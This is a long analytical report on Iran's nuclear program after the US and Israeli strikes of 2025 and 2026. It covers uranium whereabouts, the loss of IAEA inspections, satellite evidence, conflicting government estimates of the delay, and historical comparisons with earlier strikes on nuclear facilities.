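In December 2025 bulldozers began work on a new complex at Behjatabad, 62 kilometers from both Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. A road to the future tunnels followed in January, and excavated rock appeared in late April, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026). Work continued through the war. By late November Iran was building an outer barrier that will enclose about 50 square kilometers. Albright's institute has found no direct sign of enrichment and thinks the complex may be for missiles or other major weapons, but it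 doesn't rule out a nuclear purpose. Iran has many fortified military sites, so Behjatabad is weaker evidence about the nuclear program than Pickaxe Mountain, which Iran has linked to centrifuges.

### Where the uranium might be

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day the attacks began. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) warns against reading that figure as a current inventory. Albright's institute thinks 265 to 287 kilograms may be at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. If Fordow has the full 80, Natanz has between 74 and 96. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi has said the whole stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, Newsday (2025) reported. By that measure, the share at Isfahan could be enough for about six.

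These figures describe where the uranium probably was before or during the war. Iran told the IAEA on 16 June 2025 that it was taking "special measures" to protect its nuclear material, and Grossi said two weeks later that these had probably included moving some of it, which is stored in small canisters. In late October 2025 Grossi reported new movement near the stockpile but no sign of enrichment (Amiri, 2025, *IAEA chief says Iran isn't actively enriching uranium*). The following month the IAEA still believed that the uranium had not left the three sites, though Iran may have moved it within them.

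The agency has since become less willing to say where the material is or what has happened to it, and on 18 November 2026 Grossi told reporters that it could not say.

There is the same uncertainty about an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, after the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations that day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that morning. In November 2026 the agency wrote that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant and still did not know its exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

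Diplomats told Reuters they believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, and Albright and colleagues think so too. Iran's response to the IAEA gives this some support. When the IAEA asked to inspect the plant in February 2026, Iran refused and said that the plant and the tunnel complex had both come under illegal attack. A plant at a secret site elsewhere would probably have escaped the bombing.

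If the plant is in the tunnels, it may be next to most of the uranium, and a single cascade of advanced centrifuges could finish the enrichment for a bomb within weeks. Iran would also need power, ventilation and access for workers. All three entrances were blocked in July 2026, so enrichment there was unlikely unless Iran had another way in that analysts haven't found. The more worrying possibility is that Iran moved some canisters from the tunnels to a smaller site that no one is watching in the second half of 2025.

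### How the inspectors lost access

The IAEA stopped its checks when the bombing began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation. The law set conditions for resuming cooperation, including security guarantees for nuclear sites and scientists, and recognition of Iran's right to enrich uranium.

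Inspectors then regained some access. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every declared facility, including the bombed ones. By November, inspectors had visited many sites that the June attacks had not hit, Grossi told the agency's board (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

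Inspectors stopped work again after the attacks of 28 February 2026. On 17 June Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum that left the fate of the enriched uranium to a final deal. One option was for Iran to dilute it on site under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum finished three weeks later, and the United States launched new strikes, as RFE/RL's *US Strikes Targets In Iran Hours After Trump Vows To Hit 'Hard'* reported. Iran turned down requests to inspect a research reactor in Tehran and a set of laboratories. In September the IAEA's board referred the matter to the UN Security Council.

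Since then inspectors have worked only at Bushehr, Iran's nuclear power plant, where they checked the fuel in September and October. Bushehr is not part of the dispute over the 60% uranium, so inspectors learn almost nothing about the rest of the program from routine visits there.

### Can nobody see Iran rebuilding?

On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the Security Council that, since June 2025, the IAEA had "not identified any activity to repair or reconstruct" any facility damaged in the attacks of 2025 and 2026 (NDTV, 2026). He added that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. Satellite analysts had meanwhile published many images of construction. These accounts are largely compatible, because Grossi spoke only of damaged facilities and most of the construction is elsewhere.

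| Place | Hit in June 2025 | Work seen since | Does Grossi's statement cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plants | Yes | Hole filled and capped, chillers moved | Yes |
| Fordow | Yes | Holes filled, entrances left blocked | Yes |
| Isfahan surface plants | Yes | Some roads cleared | Yes |
| Isfahan tunnel entrances | Yes | One rebuilt with barriers in 2025, all buried by February 2026 | Yes, if the entrances count as part of a facility |
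| Weapons-research sites | Yes | Debris cleared, equipment apparently salvaged | Doubtful, since Iran never declared them |
| Pickaxe Mountain | No | Roads, entrances and probably interiors | No |
| Taleghan 2 at Parchin | No (destroyed in 2024) | Rebuilt and covered in concrete | No |
| Behjatabad | No (did not exist) | New tunnels and outer barrier | No |

The work on the Isfahan entrances comes closest to contradicting Grossi, because Iran rebuilt the northern one after the United States bombed it. That is repair in the ordinary sense, but he may have been thinking of the plants themselves, or may have regarded the work as protection. Either way, the rebuilt entrance doesn't contradict his main point that no one has seen Iran restoring the plants it lost.

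In written testimony earlier in 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, made the broader claim that Iran had made no effort since June 2025 to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium. Images of Natanz can't establish this, because the claim also covers undamaged and secret sites. US agencies have other sources, such as intercepted messages and informants, and Israel's strikes showed how well Israeli agents had penetrated the program. But the Israeli report about Pickaxe Mountain, if true, would make Gabbard's claim hard to maintain, and outsiders can't examine the evidence for either.

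CSIS tracked construction at Pickaxe Mountain with satellite radar, which works at night and through cloud. Flat desert reflects little of the signal back and looks dark, while walls and graded roads look bright, so comparing images over time shows where people are building. In 2026 the roads at the site grew brighter while the area of bare soil shrank. CSIS took this as a sign of traffic and paving, since fresh digging would have exposed more soil. Sharper photographs taken in July and August confirmed the traffic and paving.

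The same methods reveal very little about the inside of a mountain. Analysts can estimate how much rock Iran has removed from the size of the pile outside, but not how deep the tunnel goes, because a tunnel that slopes down leaves the same pile as a level one. Depth estimates of 80 to 100 meters for Pickaxe Mountain depend on this method. Each photograph also shows only one moment, and Albright and colleagues often could not tell whether the northern entrance at Isfahan was open on a given day. Nor do the images show whether a truck is carrying cement or centrifuges.

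In September 2025, Pezeshkian said that satellite images could not settle what was happening at Pickaxe Mountain and that inspectors should go and look. Iran has never answered the IAEA's requests to inspect the site.

Without inspectors, a lack of repairs at Natanz is also weak evidence about what Iran intends. A government would leave the plant in ruins if it had given up enrichment, but also if it had decided to enrich somewhere safer, because Israel and the United States have shown that they can strike Natanz and are watching it. After 1981, Iraq left Osirak in ruins while it worked on enrichment in secret.

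The evidence against a large hidden program is better than the evidence against a small one. Iran has lost its known conversion plant, and its known centrifuge workshops are in ruins. Replacing them would require imported equipment that sanctions now restrict. Satellites would usually record the construction of a new industrial plant, though analysts may be slow to find it. Albright's institute used older images to date the start of work at Behjatabad to within a week, but it reported the site almost a year after work began. A small site with a single cascade and a few dozen kilograms of 60% uranium would need neither the imports nor construction on that scale. Only inspectors with access to the sites and records could rule one out, because they would have to account for the canisters and for the centrifuges Iran made but never installed.

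### Iran's terms for letting them back

Iran says it can't apply safeguards normally while it is under threat. In a letter of 2 February 2026, it told the IAEA that the attacks had made normal inspections legally unenforceable and practically impossible. It repeated the argument on 3 November, citing Trump's threats to bomb more nuclear sites. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said that month that inspectors would have no access until Iran's conditions were met and the war had ended permanently. Russia and China support Iran's call for an end to hostilities and guarantees against new attacks.

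At the IAEA's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning to the damaged sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA says a state can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

Iran's safety argument has some force, since the IAEA itself withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 because of the bombing. But safety does not explain why Iran has sent the agency no written report on its uranium, which would put no inspector in danger. Iran might fear that such a report would be used as a target list. Its officials have accused the agency of complicity in the June strikes, without producing evidence.

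Iran has not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In October 2025 its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said that Iran was still meeting its safeguards commitments under the treaty while obeying its own law, according to Iran International. The IAEA rejects the claim, because that law lets Iran's Supreme National Security Council decide whether inspectors may enter. But in its letters, Iran still treats the safeguards agreement as in force, arguing only that conditions don't allow its normal application.

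Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty would give Iran little it doesn't already have. It would have to give three months' notice, which the United States and Israel could take as proof that it meant to build a bomb. By staying, Iran can claim a treaty right to enrich and tell the Security Council that the attacks on safeguarded sites were unlawful, as it did in a United Nations meeting in 2026. In 1981, Jafar likewise advised Saddam Hussein to stay in the treaty, but Iraq let inspectors in to mislead them, while Iran openly refuses to admit them. Iran might have more reason to leave if its leaders decided they wanted a bomb and no longer cared who knew.

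Neither side's conditions were close to being met at the end of 2026. On 26 November, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, called the country's nuclear development "unstoppable". On 4 December, with the war in its tenth month and fighting over the Strait of Hormuz growing, Trump said the United States could resume large-scale strikes "very quickly, very soon" (Swan, *Trump calls Iran war’s political toll a ‘small price to pay’*).

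## How governments estimated Iran's delay, and why they disagree

American aircraft bombed Fordow and Natanz on 21 June 2025. By 2 July, officials had estimated the delay to Iran's nuclear program at between a month or two and "many years", though none of them had seen inside the bombed halls. Most of these estimates are compatible, because the officials were estimating how long Iran would need to reach different goals. The officials do disagree about whether Iran can reach its enriched uranium, whether it has uncounted centrifuges, and whether its leaders have decided to build a bomb.

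### The estimates by date

*Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport 2025) collects most of the early estimates. The later American figures come from a Reuters story of May 2026. Some officials were estimating how soon Iran could run a few cascades again, which the table calls a restart, rather than the bomb clock or the plant clock. A restart would leave most of the old plant idle and is only one step towards a bomb.

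| Date | Who | Estimate | What it measures | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency (leaked) | "Maybe a few months" | Restart, in most accounts | Low |
| 25 June 2025 | CIA director John Ratcliffe | Years to rebuild several key facilities | Plant clock | No level, but he cited a "historically reliable" source |
| 25 June 2025 | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" | Bomb clock | None |
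| Late June 2025 | Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence | "Years" to rebuild Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan | Plant clock | None |
| 29 June 2025 | Rafael Grossi, IAEA | A "matter of months" | Restart | None |
| 2 July 2025 | Pentagon | "One to two years" | Not stated | None |
| Summer 2025 (reported May 2026) | US intelligence agencies | Nine months to a year in total, up from three to six months | Bomb clock | Broad consensus, with some outliers |
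| 18 March 2026 | Gabbard, written testimony | No figure; enrichment "obliterated" and no effort to rebuild it | Plant clock | None |
| May 2026 | US intelligence agencies | Unchanged by the 2026 war | Bomb clock | As for summer 2025 |

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) issued its report two days after the American bombing. The public knows it only through anonymous officials, who described it in different ways. Two people said that the underground halls at Fordow had survived, that Iran's centrifuges were largely intact, and that Iran had moved at least some of its highly enriched uranium before the strikes (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025, *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran’s nuclear*). Reuters' sources said that Iran could restart its program within months (InDaily Queensland, 2025), and one of them put the delay at only a month or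 two (Deccan Herald).

CSIS gave a different figure for the same report: Iran could have a weapon in nine months. The two figures may be compatible. If the agency thought Iran had needed three to six months for a bomb before the strikes, a delay of a few months would bring the total close to nine.

### What Reuters reported in May 2026

The most useful American estimate comes from a Reuters story by Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026), *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*. The full text, printed in The Straits Times, gives three to six months before June 2025 and nine months to a year afterwards. Iran Watch's summary gives nine months before and a year afterwards. Its earlier figure is wrong, probably because the writer mistook the low end of the later range for the earlier estimate.

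The mistake matters because the setback is the difference between the two estimates. By the summary's figures, the 2025 strikes delayed a bomb by three months. By the full text's figures, the delay was about six months, whether one subtracts the low ends (nine minus three) or the high ends (twelve minus six). Mixing the ends gives anything from three months to nine. None of these calculations gives a delay of a year, though the story's opening, about a timeline pushed back "to up to a year", is easy to misread that way.

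This estimate counts from when Iran's leaders give the order. Arab News, which carried the same story, specified that Iran would need about a year "if leaders decided to pursue that path". NDTV reported in October 2026 that most experts had thought Iran was years away from a weapon, perhaps because those experts included the time before an order.

Two months of war in 2026 did not change the estimate. The sources said that American attacks had focused on conventional forces, Iran's leadership and its arms industry, though Israel had hit some nuclear targets. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of Iran's program, was not surprised, saying that as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in underground sites that American bombs couldn't reach. Other analysts thought the 2025 strikes had left few major nuclear targets that could be destroyed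 easily and safely. US officials had considered sending ground troops into the Isfahan tunnels to take the uranium.

### How much of the disagreement goes away

The estimates do not conflict on how long Iran would need to rebuild the bombed facilities. Ratcliffe and Gabbard said it would take years, and neither the DIA nor Grossi claimed that Iran could do it in months.

The DIA and Grossi also agree about a restart, but for nearly opposite reasons. The DIA reportedly thought most of the centrifuges had survived. Grossi thought most or all of them were significantly damaged, but that Iran had the industry and knowledge to start again.

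The consensus that Reuters reported on how long Iran would need to build a bomb matches the view of two outside experts whom CSIS cites. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute argued in 2025 that Iran could build one in about a year, using surviving or new centrifuges, an undeclared site and the uranium it already had. CSIS warned that the estimate assumed no further air strikes and that a great deal would have to go right for Iran.

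The Pentagon's estimate of a one-to-two-year delay is hard to compare with the others because Davenport does not report which goal was delayed. It is longer than the six-month delay in building a bomb, and may be shorter than the time needed to rebuild three plants.

Israel's Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the strikes had set back Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons by many years, while the American agencies estimated about six months for the same goal. CSIS notes that Ratcliffe reportedly shared the Israeli assessment, and it thinks Israel's views deserve weight because Israeli agents had penetrated Iran so thoroughly. But Ratcliffe's own statement was about rebuilding facilities, so it is weak support for Israel's estimate about weapons.

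### What low confidence means

American intelligence analysts make a judgment and separately rate their confidence in it. A low rating generally means the evidence is thin, fragmentary or from doubtful sources. It doesn't mean the analysts think the judgment is probably wrong, and it doesn't indicate in which direction the judgment could be wrong.

For example, in November 2026 US agencies estimated with low confidence that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, according to World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026). The range was wide because the agencies could not tell how many missiles still worked, how many were in storage and how many Iran could dig out of its tunnels.

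The DIA's rating likewise allowed for a delay longer or shorter than a few months. It did not support Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" the program. Two days after the bombing, analysts had little new evidence, and a US official told Reuters that the government did not yet know the extent of the damage. According to Price and colleagues' sources, intelligence officials had warned before the attack that bombs might fail to destroy Fordow's underground halls. The leaked finding may therefore have been mostly that forecast plus some early images.

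Ratcliffe, Gabbard and the Israeli commission attached no confidence level to the estimates they made public, but that doesn't suggest their evidence was stronger. Outsiders can't check the new intelligence Ratcliffe cited.

### Politics in 2025

CNN reported the DIA's findings on 24 June 2025. The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong", but the Pentagon did not dispute that it existed. Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff called the leak treasonous. The administration canceled classified briefings for both houses of Congress that day, according to L'Orient Today's *U.S. strikes may have set back Iran nuclear program only months* (2025).

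Ratcliffe's statement and the Israeli commission's both appeared the next day. The Israeli government had not released an official assessment when Price and colleagues wrote. The timing suggests that both statements were replies to the leak. They may still be true, but officials were choosing which findings to release, and the CIA director chose the one about Iran's plants, where the delay was longest. The officials who leaked the DIA report also chose what to release, and their motives are not publicly known.

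Vice President JD Vance defended the word "obliteration" by defining it narrowly. He said Iran might still have its 60% enriched uranium, but if it could not enrich it to 90% or turn it into a weapon, "that is mission success". He conceded that the United States did not know whether the strikes had destroyed the stock, and said the aim had been to bury it. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that the uranium's location hardly mattered because Iran had lost the plant that would turn it into metal. Both arguments depend on how quickly Iran could replace a fairly small amount of equipment, which neither man estimated.

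### Gabbard's testimony in 2026

In June 2025 the administration had wanted Iran's delay to look long, but after it went to war on 28 February 2026, it needed the danger to look close. On 1 March the White House described the war as a campaign against an "imminent nuclear threat", according to Sen. Jon Ossoff's office (*Sen. Ossoff Presses Director of National Intelligence on Imminent Threat*).

Gabbard presented the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment to the Senate on 18 March. In her prepared text, published in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she wrote that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program, that Iran had not tried to rebuild it since, and that cement now closed the entrances to the bombed underground sites. She added that the agencies were still watching for signs of whether Iran's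 leaders would authorize a weapons program.

She did not read that passage aloud, and told the senators that Iran had been "trying to recover" from "severe damage", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why she had skipped the passage. She said time was running long, and he accused her of leaving out the parts that contradicted the president.

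The next day she used the spoken version again before the House. *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026) says that Iran had been trying to recover before the war and had "maintained the intention to rebuild" its infrastructure and enrichment capability. The published threat assessment, which described Iran as "intending to try to recover", was closer to this version than to her written testimony.

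Iran could have intended to rebuild while making no effort to do so, if it was waiting. "Trying to recover" is harder to reconcile with "no efforts", unless Gabbard meant work such as clearing debris and reinforcing the Isfahan tunnels, which satellites had recorded. The written "no efforts" sentence carries some weight because it undercut the president's stated reason for the war, so a wish to please him can't explain it. Such a wish could explain "obliterated" in the sentence before it, which was the president's own word.

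Neither Gabbard nor Ratcliffe publicly gave Congress a figure for how close Iran had been to a bomb. Asked in the House whether it had been weeks away, as Trump maintained, Gabbard declined to answer, according to ABC News, and stood by her earlier position that only the president could decide what counted as an imminent threat. Ratcliffe called Iran an immediate threat and said CIA analysts saw no genuine intent by Iran to give up its nuclear ambitions, according to the newsletter International Intrigue. But Iran could keep those ambitions without ordering a bomb, as it had apparently done since 2003.

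### Can Iran reach the uranium?

Israeli and American estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb can be years apart because they depend so heavily on whether Iran can still use its 60% enriched uranium. Goldston estimates that one advanced cascade could finish enriching a weapon's worth of that stock in 25 days, since about 99% of the work is already done. By that figure, the same cascade would take roughly seven years starting from natural uranium.

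People can therefore estimate the delay in good faith as "about a year" or "many years", depending on whether they believe Iran can dig out its stock of highly enriched uranium or has lost it for good. This comparison is crude because it leaves out Iran's less enriched uranium, which would shorten the work if Iran could reach it, and the loss of its known conversion plant, which would lengthen it.

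In July 2026 the Isfahan tunnels, where the IAEA believes Iran stored about half of its 60% enriched uranium, were still blocked. The agencies' estimate of nine months to a year presumably includes time to dig some of it out, or assumes that Iran has some elsewhere, but Reuters' sources did not break the estimate down. The canisters are too deep for American bombs to reach, and the blocked entrances keep Iran from retrieving them as long as someone is watching the site.

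### Are there hidden centrifuges?

More centrifuges could partly make up for lost uranium. Twelve advanced cascades, or about 2,000 machines, would cut the seven years in the calculation above to about seven months, if Iran had enough uranium gas to feed them.

Israeli intelligence says Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain in the fall of 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026). If this is right, it weakens the estimate that Israel's own Atomic Energy Commission published a few months before the move, that Iran's program had been delayed by many years.

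Satellite images have not confirmed or ruled out the claim, but Washington takes the site seriously. The Times of Israel's *Iran said to step up work at Pickaxe Mountain* reports that sources told CNN a planned American weapons test was linked to bombing deep underground facilities. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, reported in November 2026 that the United States had also offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program. The reward suggests that American officials think they are missing information about the program.

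### Has Iran decided?

None of the technical estimates covers whether Iran will decide to build a weapon. The US judgment that Iran had not ordered one was about its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had also issued a religious edict against weapons of mass destruction. An air strike killed him on the first day of the 2026 war, along with much of Iran's security leadership, so that judgment is weak evidence of what his successors intend.

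By October 2026, Iranian lawmakers and senior officials were calling openly for a bomb, as Sharifi describes in *With War In Limbo, Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear*. Supporters argue that Iran has already suffered the consequences of a weapons program without getting a deterrent. Opponents reply that leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or starting work on a weapon, would bring new strikes before any bomb was ready. Others think that control of the Strait of Hormuz gives Iran enough leverage. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the government to consider leaving the treaty and revising its defense doctrine, according to The Insider.

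Western officials told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the risk of a covert Iranian weapon was higher than before the first strikes a year earlier, according to The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts*. This is compatible with the agencies' estimate that the strikes added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb. The strikes may also have made Iran more likely to order one, and the loss of inspections made such an order harder to notice.

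The public debate is weak evidence of whether Iran's leaders have decided to build a bomb. Officials may want foreign governments to hear it as a threat in negotiations, and leaders who had secretly ordered a bomb would have good reason to stop lawmakers from discussing it.

### The early estimates in late 2026

Seventeen months after the strikes, nobody had seen Iran repairing any of the enrichment plants. So far, this fits the claim that Iran would need years to rebuild its three bombed sites. But Iran may not have tried, in which case the evidence doesn't show how fast it could rebuild them.

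The DIA's estimate of the delay has held up better than the findings behind it. "Maybe a few months" is close to the six-month delay to a bomb that American agencies later settled on, if the two figures can be compared at all. The DIA's finding that the centrifuges were largely intact now looks wrong, because Albright's institute concluded that none of the installed machines survived in working order. The DIA was probably right that uranium survived. But the claim that Iran had moved some of it out has no independent support, and in November 2025 the IAEA still believed that the stock had not left the three bombed sites.

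Trump said in June 2025 that the strikes had "totally destroyed" the sites and that Iran would never rebuild its nuclear facilities. The known enrichment plants have apparently stopped working, which supports his first claim. But in May 2026 his own government still estimated that Iran was within a year of a bomb. In November he said the United States had "shut them out with the nuclear", while CBS News' *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say* reported that a third round of major strikes was under discussion, according to its sources.

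Grossi's forecast can't yet be judged. He said that Iran could resume enrichment within months, not that it would. No restart is known, but Iran may have chosen not to try or may have moved the work out of sight. The Pentagon's estimate of a one-to-two-year delay runs until the middle of 2027, but the 2026 war has already made it hard to test, because any delay after February 2026 could be due to either or both sets of strikes.

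It is also still unclear whether Israel's estimate of "many years" or the American agencies' estimate of nine months to a year was more accurate. If Iran's leaders had ordered a bomb in early July 2025, the American estimate implies that Iran would have had one between April and July 2026, but it has no known bomb. Either the leaders gave no such order, the second war interrupted the work, or the agencies underestimated how far the first strikes had set Iran back.

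## What comparisons across many attacks find

The attacks on Iraq in 1981 and on Iran since 2009 are too few and too different from one another to show why some nuclear programs recover and others don't. Two American political scientists, Fuhrmann and Kreps, have compared a longer list of attacks. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), they write that some attacks made it harder for the target to build a bomb. Their evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests, because the attacks hit the programs of only four countries: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria.

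### Sixteen attacks on four programs

Their 2011 study of what the attacks achieved covers 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. It counts an attack if a state used force against a facility linked to a weapons program in order to delay a bomb. They judge an attack successful if it delayed the target's ability to build one, either by destroying a plant the program needed or by "stigmatizing" the program so that foreign suppliers stopped helping. An attack could meet this standard even if it made the leaders want a bomb more.

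According to the study, the peacetime attacks delayed their targets, but only modestly. The wartime attacks achieved less, either because the bombs missed or because the attackers didn't know where the important plants were.

The finding about peacetime rests on two Israeli strikes, on Osirak in 1981 and on Syria's reactor in 2007. If a strike had only an even chance of delaying a program, both would still succeed a quarter of the time. Reiter disputes one of the two successes, arguing that the Osirak raid did not substantially delay Iraq.

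Several of the other 14 attacks hit the same plant in the same war, so they are not separate tests. Allied forces repeatedly attacked the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's power plant at Bushehr. Some attacks are also hard to classify. In Fuhrmann's account, Iraq hit Bushehr as part of a wider campaign against economic targets, which may not count as trying to delay a bomb. Iraq's own nuclear effort had already ended in 1991, so American cruise missiles can have curtailed very little in January 1993, although Fuhrmann writes that they "significantly curtailed" Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment.

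### Programs that nobody bombed

A list of attacks leaves out the programs that rivals considered attacking and then left alone. Fuhrmann describes at least six of them.

| Program | Who considered an attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| China | United States, early 1960s | First test in 1964 |
| Israel | Egypt, 1967 | Nuclear weapons, never officially confirmed |
| South Africa | Soviet Union, 1970s | Built weapons, later gave them up |
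| Pakistan | India, 1982 to 1987 | Nuclear weapons |
| India | Pakistan, 1984 | Nuclear weapons (first test in 1974) |
| North Korea | South Korea, 1991; United States, 1994 | First test in 2006 |

All six countries ended up with nuclear weapons, and none of the four whose programs came under attack is known to have built one. We can learn little about the effect of bombing from this difference, because attackers choose their targets. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq and Syria each had one main plant whose loss would hold up everything else, which made success more likely. The United States held back from attacking China and North Korea partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. India dropped its plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because it feared international condemnation. States that could impose severe consequences on an attacker often also had the means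 to finish a bomb.

The choice of targets can also make attacks look less effective than they are. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state rarely attacks a nuclear program unless it has a history of violent conflict with the program's owner. A government with such a history has more reason than most to want a bomb, and so to rebuild. States also can't attack programs they haven't found. Israeli intelligence missed Libya's entirely, according to the BESA Center's *Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), by Dany Shoham, a former Israeli military intelligence analyst.

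Other governments gave up a route to the bomb under pressure from an ally. RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025) describes how in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea not to buy a French reprocessing plant and Taiwan to shut down a heavy-water reactor. Collins (2025), in *Military strikes won’t keep Iran from becoming a nuclear state; diplomacy will*, concludes from his own research that strikes tend not to work and that broad diplomatic efforts do better. Comparing strikes with diplomacy also involves a selection problem, because South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for protection, while Washington had no comparable leverage over Saddam Hussein or Iran's clerical leaders.

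### Osirak in 1980, Bushehr and al-Kibar

Iran bombed Osirak before Israel did. In 1977, when the Shah still ruled, Israel proposed a joint strike on Iraq's nuclear sites, but Iran was not interested. Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and within days Iranian F-4 Phantoms attacked the reactor on their way home from another bombing raid. They caused only minor damage, and some French technicians stayed at the site.

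Iran's failed raid can be compared with Israel's successful one about eight months later because both hit the same program under the same ruler. Saddam left his leading physicist, Jafar, in detention after the Iranian raid but put him to work on a bomb after the Israeli one. Being bombed was apparently not enough to start the covert program, but losing the reactor may have been. The comparison is imperfect because the attackers also differed. Iraq was already at war with Iran and learned little about its enemy from one more air raid, whereas it was not then fighting Israel, which Saddam believed had nuclear weapons.

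Iraq bombed Bushehr seven times, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995). The first raid, on 24 March 1984, did light damage. Two more followed in 1985, one in 1986, two in 1987 and the last in 1988. The paper's conclusion that the raids destroyed most of Iran's known capability to produce material for weapons is too strong, because the reactor was unfinished and had never made plutonium, and Iran had no plant to extract it.

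The raids also explain only part of the delay at Bushehr. The West German contractor had stopped work after the 1979 revolution, and West Germany declined to resume the project after the war. Russia took over in the 1990s and promised to finish the first unit by 1999. A Washington Institute analysis attributed the repeated delays that followed to technical and financial problems. Bushehr first supplied electricity in 2011, 23 years after the last raid. By then Iran had thousands of centrifuges at Natanz, so the reactor's slow recovery had not kept it from pursuing uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb.

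As far as anyone has shown, Syria never rebuilt its nuclear program. With North Korean help, it had built a reactor at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, of a type suited to making plutonium. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoir that the bombing would have been easy, but that attacking without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor alone in September 2007, before it had started operating. Few governments condemned the raid, and Syria bulldozed what was left, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more.

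Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, so rebuilding it would have exposed the denial as false. After a few years, the case also stopped being a test of Syria's ability to recover, because civil war broke out in 2011, the Islamic State later held the area around the site, and the government that had built the reactor fell in December 2024. So although Israel's raid is a good explanation for why Syria had no reactor in 2010, it explains little about why Syria has none today.

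### Why some programs recover

Writers on these cases usually explain recovery by whether the program depended on foreign suppliers, how much its own engineers knew, whether pressure continued after the attack, and how determined the leaders were. The table covers suppliers and pressure but leaves out know-how and determination, because outsiders often infer both from whether the program recovered.

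| Attack | Main source of what was lost | Pressure afterwards | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1980 | France | War with Iran | The reactor, barely damaged |
| Osirak, 1981 | France | War with Iran; inspections of declared sites | No reactor, but covert enrichment |
| Bushehr, 1984–88 | West Germany | Further raids until 1988 | A finished plant, 23 years later |
| Iraq's enrichment sites, 1991 | Mostly Iraq, with imported machinery | Inspectors free to search; sanctions | Nothing |
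| Al-Kibar, 2007 | North Korea | Inspectors' questions; civil war from 2011 | Nothing known |
| Natanz, 2009–10 | Iran | Sanctions; later sabotage | Most or all broken centrifuges, within about six months |
| Natanz and Fordow, 2025 | Iran | A second war in 2026 | Neither plant so far; construction elsewhere |

Dependence on foreign suppliers explains fairly well whether a country rebuilt the same plant. Iraq and Syria could not replace their reactors without a willing seller. Iran needed a new supplier to finish Bushehr, but quickly replaced the centrifuges it made itself. Supplier dependence explains much less about whether a country kept trying to get a bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps cite France's refusal to help Iraq after 1981 as an example of stigma deterring suppliers. But German engineers and European firms were helping Iraq build centrifuges by the end of that decade, so the stigma did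 not spread far.

**Know-how.** *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* (Agahi, 2026) argues that nuclear programs depend on tacit knowledge, which scientists gain through experience and can't always pass on in written instructions. An attacker can't dismantle this knowledge as it could a centrifuge. For this reason, Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted in 2012 that Iran could rebuild destroyed facilities "in relatively short order". Iran had already recovered quickly at Natanz after Stuxnet. The plants bombed in June 2025 don't test the prediction, because Iran may have chosen not to repair them. If its engineers are waiting to rebuild, their skills may fade, as those of Iraq's scientists did in the 1990s.

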